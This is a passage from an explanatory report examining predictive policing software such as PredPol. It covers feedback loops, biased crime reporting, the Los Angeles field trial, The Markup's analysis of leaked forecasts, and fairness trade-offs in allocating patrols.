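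Whether a loop runs away also depends on how officers are assumed to find crime. In the urn model, an officer finds crime at the true rate. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) models a police force in which each officer can catch one offender, and always does if any are left. If the force sends ten officers to a district and they catch six people, it knows there were six offenders. If they catch ten, it knows only that there were at least ten. A program that treats this as exactly ten will underestimate crime wherever the force sends too few officers.

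Elzayn and colleagues designed a method that treats such full counts as minimums and proved that it overcomes the feedback loop if the daily number of crimes in each district follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. Police records from Philadelphia for 2006 to 2016 fitted that pattern well, and the method quickly learned the right allocation in a simulation based on them. But the simulation treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes there were. They also proved that without an assumption about the pattern of crime, any method certain to reach a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn, which is impractical.

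Ensign and colleagues treat patrols in proportion to crime as the right allocation. Elzayn and colleagues want two people who commit the same crime in different districts to have the same chance of being caught. These goals can conflict. Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, with 100 offenders in the first and 50 in the second, and the police have 30 officers who can each stop one person. Dividing the officers in proportion to crime puts 20 in the first district and 10 in the second. If officers can recognise offenders, they will catch 20 percent of them in both districts. If they stop people at random, every resident, offender or not, has a 2 percent chance of being stopped in the first district and a 1 percent chance in the second. A police force that knew the true crime rates would therefore still have to choose between the two goals.

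### If patrols prevent crime

The most serious objection to the urn model and to Lum and Isaac's simulation is that, in both, patrols never prevent crime. If they did, the forecast for a flagged area could fall and the officers would move on.

Whether extra patrols raise or lower recorded crime, and so which way the feedback loop runs, depends on how much crime they prevent and how much they uncover. Suppose police would learn of a share *r* of the crimes in an area without extra patrols, and that patrols raise this share to *R* while preventing a fraction *d* of the crimes. Recorded crime rises only if (1 − *d*) × *R* is greater than *r*. For drug possession, *r* is close to zero, so almost any patrol that finds drugs will add to the record. For burglary, police learn of roughly 41 percent of cases without extra patrols. If patrols prevented 30 percent of burglaries, recorded burglary would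 rise only if police learned of more than about 59 percent of the rest. That is unlikely, because an officer driving past a house usually can't tell that somebody broke into it the night before.

A figure of about 30 percent comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), Jabri's study of an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. PredPol flagged 24 boxes there in each police district for every shift. In November 2019, the daytime forecasts began to include home and commercial burglaries, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with boxes that were chosen the same way after it but not given to officers.

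When officers received a box, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3. Crime did not seem to move to the surrounding boxes. But calls about gunshots roughly doubled, rising by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. Perhaps officers heard shots themselves, or residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Traffic incidents seemed to rise too, although the statistical evidence is weak.

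Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. The forecasts in this jurisdiction used gunshot calls and most of the serious crimes she measured, but not traffic incidents. Serious crime fell by several times more than gunshot calls rose, so on balance the predicted risk for a patrolled box probably fell afterwards. This is the reverse of the loop in the urn. She had no data on where patrol cars went, so her figures describe the effect of giving officers a box, whether or not they visited it. A weaker loop did not make the results of policing equal, as arrests for serious violence in the flagged boxes fell among white people, with no clear fall among Black people.

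Mathematicians who model burglary usually assume that police deter crime. *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (2021) describes how they multiply the amount of crime in a place by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the number of officers grows. Enough police will always suppress crime in such a model, so its results can't be evidence that police suppress crime in reality.

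If police deter crime, the effect over time can depend on how late their data arrive. Hao, Mily and colleagues (2026), in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, simulated officers who use delayed data to move towards places with more burglary. They measured the delay against the period in which one burglary makes another likely. With a delay of half that period, burglary settled at the same steady level everywhere. With a delay of five periods, the police kept arriving after burglars had moved on, and crime rose and fell in cycles while hot spots moved around the map. With a delay of fifty periods, the rises and falls were smaller and irregular. When the delay was so long that the data effectively never changed, permanent hot spots formed that the police could not control.

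In these runs, no area comes close to receiving every patrol. But the police in the burglary model receive true crime counts, though late, and patrols never uncover a crime that would otherwise go unrecorded. The urn model omits deterrence and the burglary model omits the bias in police data, so neither can show which effect is larger.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) models an inspector watching a place that switches at random between high and low risk. The inspector gets new data only by catching offenders. An inspector who considers only today's risk stops looking once the place seems safe, and then fails to notice when it becomes dangerous again. In the long run, this inspector does no better than one who ignores the data. An inspector who keeps looking in order to learn does better, and offenders also offend less because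 they expect to be watched. That advantage disappears if offenders can see the same data as the inspector.

A feedback loop can also harm people in neglected areas, not only those in the heavily patrolled neighbourhoods that most critics worry about, because the police have stopped collecting the information that would give them a reason to return.

### Is the theory of crime to blame?

PredPol's aftershock formula is based on an idea that criminologists call the near-repeat theory. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argued that this theory can create a biased feedback loop by itself, even when the data contain no bias.

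To test for a feedback loop, researchers simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so no cell was more dangerous than another. Police recorded 30 percent of crimes by default, and more in cells where PredPol's forecast was high. By day 10 a loop was visible, and by day 48 the cells had separated into a heavily policed group and a neglected one. A few cells had more crime by chance, which raised their forecasts, and the extra recording then kept the forecasts high.

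But Chapman and colleagues also ran a small test in which patrols produced no records. PredPol then correctly treated the random crime as background, and no loop appeared. They concluded that the reinforcement came from "the police dispatch informed by PredPol". The cells also did not separate when patrols added only a little to what police would have recorded anyway. Both results suggest that the loop comes from the records patrols create, and contradict the claim that the theory is enough on its own.

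Semsar and colleagues pointed out in their Baltimore study that the hot spots disappeared in the test without police records, which changed the data but not the model. They also suggested that the hot spots might be due to having too few officers, since only ten regions would get officers. That second objection doesn't fit the method Chapman and colleagues describe, in which the chance of recording a crime rises gradually with a cell's forecast.

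Feedback also runs away in the simpler urn model, which uses only a count of past incidents and no theory of crime.

The choice of model can still affect how quickly a loop develops. The aftershock term makes a forecast jump after a single new record, while adding one ball to an urn that already holds a thousand hardly changes the mix. Semsar and colleagues concluded that both the data and the model mattered, and that bias sometimes faded before growing again instead of building up steadily as it does in the urn model. They did not model deterrence either.

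Chapman and colleagues' results also suggest that the loop depends on there being a lot of crime. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, an average of ten per cell. When they used lower numbers based on English police records, the loop was weaker, but the recorded crimes then had little correlation with the true ones.

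## Do victims' reports or simpler crime maps avoid the problem?

In the urn model and the Oakland simulation, the loop starts when officers record crimes they witness. PredPol and Azavea, which built a competing product called HunchLab, said their forecasts used different data. PredPol called its crime reports "victim data" and left out drug offences and traffic citations. Azavea concentrated on property and violent crime. For minor disorder, it used the public's calls for service, which it considered free of "enforcement bias".

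Victims' reports are a good answer for burglary and car theft, since officers rarely catch either in progress. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, cite figures showing that victims and witnesses account for about 80 percent of the crimes reported to police, and officers on the scene for about 6 percent. Using only reports gave the correct split of patrols in the urn model, but that model assumes that victims everywhere are equally likely to call.

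### Who calls the police

Differences in reporting rates between neighbourhoods distort a crime map, but a low rate alone does not. If victims reported 30 percent of burglaries in every neighbourhood, the one with the most burglaries would still have the most reports.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reviews the research on who reports crime. Victims are more likely to call the police if they are older or female, or if their attacker had a weapon or injured them. The evidence does not show that Black neighbourhoods report least. In one American study, police heard about 44 percent of assaults in which victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other combinations. Poverty has no consistent effect. People in disadvantaged neighbourhoods are less likely to report minor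 assaults, but researchers have not found the same for robbery or aggravated assault.

Nobody can tell the direction of the error from a map of race or income. To find it, a city would need its own survey, with enough interviews to compare districts. The American victimization survey is far too coarse for that.

### Missing hot spots in Bogotá

Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 people across all 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent depending on the district, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

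Akpinar and colleagues used these figures to simulate six years of crime. They divided the city into one-kilometre squares and generated crimes across them with an aftershock model. They then deleted crimes at random until each district had the number implied by its victimization rate and its population, which they scaled down to a fortieth to save computing time. The remaining crimes served as the true crime. To simulate the crimes reported to police, the researchers kept each of these with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate.

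The researchers trained one copy of the forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. For each of 189 days, they marked the 50 squares with the highest forecasts from each copy as hot spots, covering about 6 percent of the city. They repeated the exercise 50 times. The copy trained on all the crimes produced about the right number of hot spots in each district. The copy trained on reported crimes produced too few in districts where few victims report and too many in districts where many do.

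| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Lowest true crime rate at which a square became a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 a day |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 a day |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 a day |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 a day |

The last column gives daily averages in simulated crimes. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would send a patrol. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city but got 20 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy got 126 percent of its correct number, or about three squares too many each day.

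Applied to the whole population, the survey figures imply that Kennedy had about 141,000 victims over the six months and Usaquén about 90,000, a ratio of 1.6. But Kennedy's victims would have made about 39,600 reports and Usaquén's about 11,700, a ratio of 3.4. A model trained only on reports will therefore overestimate the ratio of victims between the two districts by a factor of about two.

The error did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest districts in Bogotá, while Kennedy is working and lower class. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low reporting rate, 17 percent. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's rate may be low because it has more burglary and theft, which victims may consider less serious. In a city where victims in poor districts report the smallest share of crimes, the same mechanism would move patrols away from those districts.

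This was close to a best case for the software, because the simulated crimes followed the same kind of formula that the model assumes. Real crime would add other errors. The district figures are rough, though. If the chamber interviewed equal numbers in each district, Usaquén's 13 percent would come from about a dozen people who had reported a crime. The survey also groups people by where they live, while the simulation applies those rates to crimes committed in each district.

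The simulation also did not include any effect of patrols, so the displacement stays constant and does not grow through a feedback loop. The same share of Usaquén's crimes goes unrecorded every year. The displacement could grow if patrols made residents more willing to call, as the extra gunshot calls in Jabri's study might suggest, or shrink if patrols in Kennedy deterred crime.

Brantingham, the PredPol co-founder, had earlier tested how errors in police records affected the aftershock model. According to Semsar and colleagues, he removed between 2 and 20 percent of crimes from a real dataset, as if officers had downgraded them, and found that the bias had to be substantial before the model's parameters changed noticeably. When he added crimes instead, an increase of 10 percent was enough to change them. The errors he tested were much smaller than those in Bogotá. If victims in Usaquén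 reported crimes as often as those in Antonio Nariño, where the reporting rate was 33 percent, Usaquén's police would have about two and a half times as many reports.

### Correcting for silence

A city that knows each district's reporting rate could divide the number of reports by that rate. If 13 percent of victims in a district report, each report would count as 1/0.13, or 7.7 crimes. Akpinar and colleagues tried this, and the number of hot spots was about right in most districts. But the model often placed them in the wrong squares within the district.

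Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate also magnifies random variation. Suppose two squares in Usaquén have ten crimes each, and 13% of crimes there are reported. Each square will produce 1.3 reports on average, but one might easily produce one report and the other two. After the correction, the first appears to have 7.7 crimes and the second 15.4. To correct each square properly, the city would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of tiny areas.

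Wu and Frias-Martinez instead used a forecasting model that estimates how much crime goes unreported in each census tract from facts such as its poverty, unemployment and share of residents who speak no English. They tested it on 2020 crime records from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. Its forecasts were fairer across racial and ethnic groups but less accurate than those of models without the correction. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected even if the correction works, because there is no list of unreported crimes to check forecasts against, so correctly predicting one would count as an error.

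Using a simpler model did not help in Bogotá. Akpinar and colleagues also forecast each square's crime from a weighted average of its own recent counts, and hot spots moved between districts in much the same way as with the aftershock model.

### Ordinary maps in Baltimore

Police drew crime maps long before they bought forecasting software, so a city that cancels its software contract will probably go back to maps. Semsar and colleagues compared the maps with the software in a simulation of Baltimore, which used the city's real crime records and covered 300 days from 1 January 2019.

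They tested the aftershock model against two density maps. A density map places a small smooth bump at the location of each past crime and adds the bumps together, so the highest points show where crime has been most concentrated. One map used the past month of crime and the other a longer history, starting with a year. They ran each method in eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assaults), and the source of the data. In half of the scenarios, the program received data only on crimes that officers had discovered. In the other half, it also received a random 40 percent of all crimes as reports from the public.

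Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the assigned neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75 percent chance and three had 87.5 percent. Semsar and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected. For fairness, they compared the average share of officers in Black and white neighbourhoods, with and without adjusting for each neighbourhood's share of crime. They also measured how unevenly each method spread officers across individual neighbourhoods.

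Averaged over the 300 days, the aftershock model was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in five or six, depending on the measure. The one-month map, which is closest to what police usually do, was the least accurate in six scenarios and spread officers most unevenly in all eight. The one-year map usually had the largest racial gap.

But the aftershock model's advantage shrank over time. It came to distribute officers more unequally across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, while the one-month map did so in six and the one-year map in three. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six scenarios. A city that ran a trial for a few months might therefore choose the method that would do worse over several years, although 300 days is too short to be sure.

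The racial results depended on which crimes the program used. With aggravated assaults, nine of the ten neighbourhoods that the aftershock model most often over-policed were Black; the exception was Downtown. With all crimes, eight of the ten were white, including Canton and Mount Vernon. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations, but with all crimes the trend was usually towards white ones. A vendor that switches crime types may therefore change which neighbourhoods get too many patrols without reducing the total error.

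These results are weak evidence about the vendors' argument, because Semsar and colleagues used the same 40 percent reporting rate in every neighbourhood. The simulation shows what happens when patrols add discoveries to evenly reported crime, but not when people in some neighbourhoods don't report crime. It also treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so a method scores well on accuracy if it sends officers where police have recorded crime before. A 50 percent chance of detection is also far too high for burglary. With a more realistic figure, patrols would add fewer records and the loop would probably be weaker.

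The methods may also rank differently elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues cite work in Pittsburgh in which a simple moving average captured more crime than aftershock models did.

### Would an experienced officer notice?

Software only recommends where to patrol, so a commander who knows that Usaquén's residents rarely call the police could send more officers there anyway. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether police make this adjustment. In September 2025 the researchers recruited 182 captains of the National Police of Colombia who were training for promotion in Bogotá. The captains had served for an average of 14 years, and a quarter had just been running a police station. Captains in Colombia often use crime reports to decide where to send patrols, although only about 31 percent of crimes are reported.

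In each round, a captain saw the number of crime reports, and usually the reporting rate, for two imaginary neighbourhoods and had to pick the one with more crime. Captains earned $5 if their answer in a randomly chosen round was correct. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. Neighbourhood A has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75 percent, and neighbourhood B has 100 reports and a rate of 50 percent. A therefore had 160 crimes and B had 200, so B is the right answer even though A has more reports.

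Captains chose correctly 77 percent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime. They were right 41 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, when they had to adjust for reporting rates, as in the example. The researchers call this 36-point drop "selection neglect", meaning that people treat the cases they can see as if they were typical of all cases. A captain who always went by the raw number of reports would have scored 100 percent on the first kind of question and zero on the second, so many captains must have adjusted some of the time.

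Difficulty with arithmetic explained only part of the drop in accuracy. Captains had an on-screen calculator, and the drop was still large among those who had answered every maths question correctly. When captains could choose one extra fact to see with the number of reports, 36 percent chose something other than the reporting rate, such as the neighbourhood's unemployment rate, which was unrelated to crime in the experiment. Those who believed that real crime reports were biased made the adjustment fairly well, but accuracy fell by 49 points among those who trusted crime reports most.

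González and colleagues then gave some captains recommendations from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, and told them about the correction. The algorithm was right in 78 percent of the cases where the correction mattered, but captains who had neglected reporting rates in earlier rounds overrode it in 69 percent of those cases. Other captains received recommendations from an algorithm that used only raw reports, and those who had neglected reporting rates overrode it only 18 percent of the time. On average, the corrected algorithm did not reduce selection neglect, because the captains who most needed the correction usually overrode it.

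The experiment also produced a feedback loop without any patrols or forecasting software. Some captains chose between two imaginary cities that had the same amount of crime, but one city's reporting rates were 30 percentage points higher on average. They picked that city 18 points more often than the other. For some of these captains, picking a city also raised its reporting rate by 15 points in the next round. In that group, 37 percent picked the same city six times in a row, though correct choices would have produced such a run only about 3 percent of the time.

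The study departed from its original plan in a few ways that matter little for so large an effect. The researchers had intended to estimate how much weight each officer gave to raw reports, rather than to compare accuracy (*Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The difference between the task and the real job matters more. The captains had a minute for each choice and knew nothing about the imaginary places, whereas a station commander knows the streets and may have other reasons to distrust the numbers. But the captains were also shown an exact reporting rate for each neighbourhood, which a station commander doesn't have.

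### What police do with a report

A victim's call becomes data only after an officer writes it down, and officers have sometimes had reasons not to. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes a survey in which more than a hundred retired senior New York officers said that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some commanders had gone to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. A later audit, commissioned by the police, confirmed that the force had downgraded reported crimes. In 2015 New York signed a contract with Azavea for a system that would learn from the city's past crime data. As of 2019, neither the police nor the company had explained what they would do about the manipulated records.

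In Los Angeles, police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Nobody discovered the error until 2015, after the force had started working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence showing whether those records went into the software.

The 2019 paper "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" defines dirty data as records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, and looks for places where police might have built forecasts on them. It identifies 13 jurisdictions that developed or used predictive systems around the time that a government investigation or court settlement documented police misconduct. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

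The critics' strongest case is Chicago. The city's heat list scored people using arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, during years when, according to investigators, its police stopped people unlawfully and used unconstitutional force, mostly against Black residents. The version the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and 56 percent of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score. But PredPol and HunchLab said they did not use arrest records, so Chicago's list is not evidence against their argument about victims' reports.

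New Orleans is more relevant to that argument, because federal investigators found that police there had failed to respond adequately to violence against women or to investigate it properly. A woman's report of an attack could be left out of the data or recorded as a less serious crime. That kind of misconduct makes a place look safer than it is, whereas unlawful arrests make it look more dangerous. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that manipulated records can also lead to under-policing, but they consider over-policing of minority communities the more serious civil rights problem.

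Their study shows that police could have used tainted data, but it doesn't measure how much that data changed any forecast. For most of the nine jurisdictions, they could not find out exactly which records the software used, which they blame on secrecy by police and vendors. They also doubt that anyone could separate the good records from the bad. That seems too pessimistic for some crimes. A false drug arrest does not make the record of a car theft in the same city unreliable, although if a force invents arrests, its other records all deserve less trust.

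### Which crimes give the fairest map?

Using victims' reports instead of arrests and drug offences removes most of the records that patrols create, and so most of what drives the feedback loop. But neither this change nor a simpler map made from the same records corrects for crimes that victims don't report or officers don't record.

The remaining error depends on the crime. American police learn of about 75 percent of car thefts nationally. Since no area can report more than 100 percent, an area's reporting rate can exceed that average by at most a third. For burglary, where the average is 41 percent, an area's rate could be up to 2.4 times the average, and for other household theft, at 25 percent, up to four times. Differences in reporting can therefore exaggerate forecasts of car theft the least, though an area where few people call could still fall well below the average. Assault is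 harder to forecast fairly because the police also have to decide how serious it was, as the Los Angeles records show.

A police force that forecasts only well-reported crimes will have a fairer map but will plan its patrols around the victims who already call. Akpinar and colleagues cite a national estimate that police learned of only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults in 2018. Leaving those crimes out of the software would avoid a biased forecast but would not help police learn about the other 75 percent.

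## What happened when police used predictions?

PredPol's founders tested their software on real patrols years before Lum and Isaac simulated it. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three Los Angeles police divisions ran a trial in which officers patrolled boxes picked by either the aftershock model or a human crime analyst, chosen at random each day. The founders concluded that their forecasts cut crime without making arrests more biased.

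### A coin toss in Los Angeles

Every day in Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, the model and an analyst each picked 20 boxes to target burglary, car theft and theft from cars. A random number generator then determined which map to hand out. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers had to "get in the box" whenever they had time between calls, and could do whatever they thought best there. After dropping the days when the analyst was absent, Mohler and colleagues had 249 days with the model's maps and 261 with the analysts'.

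The model predicted where crimes would happen better than the analyst did. In Southwest, the researchers tested each map on days when officers were following the other one, so that patrols would not deter the crimes being counted. The model's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 percent, while random boxes would have contained about 1 percent. The analyst's map was a fairly weak comparison, though, since a map based only on counts of the past week's crimes would have done about as well as the analyst's.

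Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the model's maps cut crime by 7.4 percent, while patrols using the analysts' maps cut it by 3.5 percent. Each figure compares days when officers spent a lot of time in the boxes with days when they spent little, not the model's days with the analysts' days. On the model's days, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At the average amount of patrol, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58.

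Officers received a randomly chosen map, but the time they spent in the boxes depended on how many calls they had to answer. On quiet days, officers have more free time and there may also be less crime, so some of the 7.4 percent could come from quiet days rather than patrols.

The trial also does not establish that the model beat the analysts. Each 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes on the model's days and 0.47 fewer on the analysts' days. The difference of 0.51 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67, which measures how far it might be off by chance. A difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance even if the two methods worked equally well.

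Because a coin toss decided which map officers used each day, crime on the model's days can be compared directly with crime on the analyst's days, and the difference was small. In Foothill, police recorded 346 target crimes on the model's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. In Southwest they recorded 981 and 986, on 117 days each. In North Hollywood the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day. Overall, the model's days had about 1 percent less crime. With some 4,000 crimes, chance could move that figure by about 6 percent in either direction, so the trial was too small to detect the four-point advantage that the headline figures suggest. If a patrol also deterred crime on the following day, when officers might have the other map, the comparison would understate the benefit.

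All five academics on the paper, including Mohler and Brantingham, held stock in PredPol. The other two authors worked for police forces that took part in the research. According to R Street, the Los Angeles police's inspector general later concluded that there was too little data to show that PredPol had reduced crime.

### Who was arrested?

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined the trial's arrest records. A note in the paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol.

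They first compared the racial mix of arrests on the two kinds of day and found no sign of a difference. The p-value was 0.70, meaning that if the maps made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 70 percent of the time. For arrests inside the boxes alone, the p-value was 0.40. Total arrests in each division were also about the same on both kinds of day, except in Southwest, where they were slightly lower on the model's days.

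Inside the boxes, however, police made about twice as many arrests on days when the model chose them. Brantingham and colleagues thought this was because the model picked places with more crime, so they divided arrests by recorded crimes.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, model's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
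| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the fall in Foothill was too large to put down to chance. This is reasonably good evidence that officers were not making large numbers of drug arrests in the areas the model flagged. When officers discover a crime themselves, they usually have somebody to arrest, so a surge in such incidents should have raised the ratio.

But the arrests were also concentrated in fewer places. In Southwest, 97 percent of the model's boxes appeared again the next day and 62 percent were still there after 30 days, compared with 27 percent and 3 percent of the analyst's boxes. People living on the blocks the model chose most often would have seen patrols day after day, while the analyst moved officers around. Counting arrests by race across a whole division does not show this difference.

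Arrests are also a small part of what police do. Brantingham and colleagues cite about 1.5 million contacts a year between the Los Angeles police and the public, 1.6 percent of them arrests. They had no data on how often officers stopped, searched or questioned people in the boxes. They thought it unlikely that stops had risen without arrests rising too, but because so few contacts end in an arrest, a moderate increase in stops would be hard to see in the arrest counts.

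The bigger limitation is that the trial only compares the model with analysts' maps. If the maps already led to biased arrests, and the model led to equally biased ones, the trial would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. Yet they conclude that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests", which is more than a comparison with analysts can establish.

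The design would also have hidden a slow feedback loop, because the model and the analysts used the same crime records, including reports from each other's days. If patrols in the model's boxes had added crimes to the records on Monday, both maps would have used those crimes on Tuesday. The distortion would have built up in both maps and cancelled out when the researchers compared them. To detect a loop, the researchers would have needed to use the model in only some districts, perhaps for several years, and keep those districts' records separate. The loop would probably have been weak anyway, because the targets were burglary and car theft.

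Jabri's study came closer to the missing comparison because it set boxes that officers received against boxes they did not. She found a racial gap in arrests for serious violence that was statistically significant once she included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019). Arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, also shifted towards Black people. The Los Angeles trial could have missed both effects if analysts' boxes also produced them.

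### Nearly six million real forecasts

In 2021 The Markup examined forecasts PredPol had sent to its customers. The technology site Gizmodo had found them on an unprotected server, through links on the Los Angeles police website. The reporters kept 5.9 million forecasts, made between February 2018 and January 2021 for 38 American cities and counties, and matched them to census figures for neighbourhoods of about 1,600 people.

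In 28 of the 38 places, the neighbourhoods with the fewest forecasts were whiter than the city or county as a whole. In the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts, Black people were over-represented in 25 places, Latino people in 21 and white people in 8. Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in 27.

The Markup wrote that the software "relentlessly targeted" neighbourhoods where poor people and people of colour lived. That describes some towns better than others. The median correlation between a neighbourhood's forecasts and its share of Black residents was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a few suburbs the pattern disappeared, because many forecasts were for shopping-centre car parks in well-off areas. Neighbourhood averages may understate the disparity, though, because a neighbourhood is much bigger than one of PredPol's boxes. The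 reporters found that in 36 of 46 mostly white neighbourhoods whose population had changed little since the last detailed census, the forecasts fell most often on blocks where more Black or Latino people lived.

Jacksonville, a small town in Texas, had the most extreme numbers. Over 614 days, PredPol predicted 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex, the Sweet Union Apartments. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. Most of the others were for drug possession or outstanding warrants. PredPol said the town had set up too many shifts, so it received repeated forecasts.

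PredPol also made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, although the company's reply to the Oakland study was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol advised police against including such crimes but that police made their own decisions.

He also said that if some areas received more boxes, it was because people there reported more crime. The Markup couldn't test this because, unlike Lum and Isaac, its reporters had no independent measure of crime in each neighbourhood. They showed who lived where the software forecast crime, but not whether those areas got more forecasts than their level of crime would justify.

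The reporters sent more than 100 requests for records to find out what police did with the forecasts, and eleven forces supplied data on arrests. In areas with forecasts, the arrest rate was about the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. In all 11 places, the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had more arrests per head than the rest of the city or county. The software pointed to places where police were already making arrests, but a forecast for a particular day did not seem to change how many they made.

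One explanation is that patrols don't affect arrests. Another is that officers ignored the forecasts. Nearly every force refused to say whether officers had visited the boxes. In Los Angeles, the inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations. If officers rarely followed the software, it could not have done much harm or prevented much crime.

### How often should a forecast be right?

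Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, was the only place that gave The Markup more than a few days of data on officers' visits. Two years later, The Markup used the data to check whether the forecasts came true. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) covers 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018, all for places that officers had not visited. Each forecast was for a type of crime in a box 500 feet across during a shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or less than half a percent, matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

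This result means little without knowing how often a random guess would be right, which The Markup did not calculate. The chance that a random box will contain a given type of crime during a shift is roughly the number of those crimes in the shift divided by the number of boxes in the city. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 670 boxes. If there were one burglary in every shift, a random burglary forecast would be right about 0.15 percent of the time.

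For random forecasts of robbery and aggravated assault to be right 0.6 percent of the time, the city would need about four of these crimes in every shift, or more than eight a day. That is hard to believe, since the busiest day of the period had 22 crimes of all types, so the software was probably doing better than chance. For random burglary forecasts to be right 0.1 percent of the time, the city would need only about one and a half burglaries a day. That is quite possible for a city of this size, so the software's burglary forecasts may have been no better than chance.

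For comparison, the software's most favorable results came from the Los Angeles trial. In the Southwest division, the model correctly predicted 46 crimes over 117 days. It chose 20 boxes in each of two daily shifts, or 4,680 in total, so about 1 percent of its boxes had a target crime during the shift. With randomly chosen boxes, the rate would have been about 0.2 percent. Even a good forecast will usually be wrong, because crime in any one small box is so rare.

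A forecast can be several times better than chance and still be of little use to an officer. At Plainfield's success rate, an officer would have to spend an entire shift in each of more than 230 boxes to be there for one predicted crime, and the software gave Plainfield about 80 boxes a day. Patrolling a box where no crime was going to happen achieves nothing, even if the aim is to deter crime rather than witness it, as PredPol would argue.

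Officers in Plainfield recorded visits to 129 of the 23,760 boxes, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The city had paid $20,500 for its first year of the service. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," said David Guarino, a police captain. But PredPol's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino could not explain the quotation, and the reporters could not reach the sergeant, who had retired.

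### The price of equal patrols in Indianapolis

PredPol's founders published another study in the same year as their paper on arrests, but the company gave it much less attention. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018) examined how evenly forecasts would spread patrols across racial groups in Indianapolis. They fitted an aftershock model to the city's 2012 records of aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, used it to pick the 50 riskiest cells for each day of 2013, and counted the residents of those cells by race.

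Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much patrol per person as white residents, depending on the crime, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. These ratios are at least as large as most of those in the Oakland simulation, even though the Indianapolis data contained no drug crimes. The founders' Los Angeles results compared the model with analysts, not with an equal share of patrols, so they do not conflict with these ratios. No officer followed the Indianapolis forecasts, so the study estimates exposure to patrols, not what police would have done.

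The researchers then built a version of the model that tries to share patrols equally. For each racial group, they calculated *p*, the share of its members who live in a flagged cell on an average day. They measured unfairness, *F*, by taking the difference in *p* between each pair of groups, squaring it, and adding up the results. The program normally looks for the settings that best fit the crime data. In the new version, it looks for the highest value of

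fit to the crime data − χ × F

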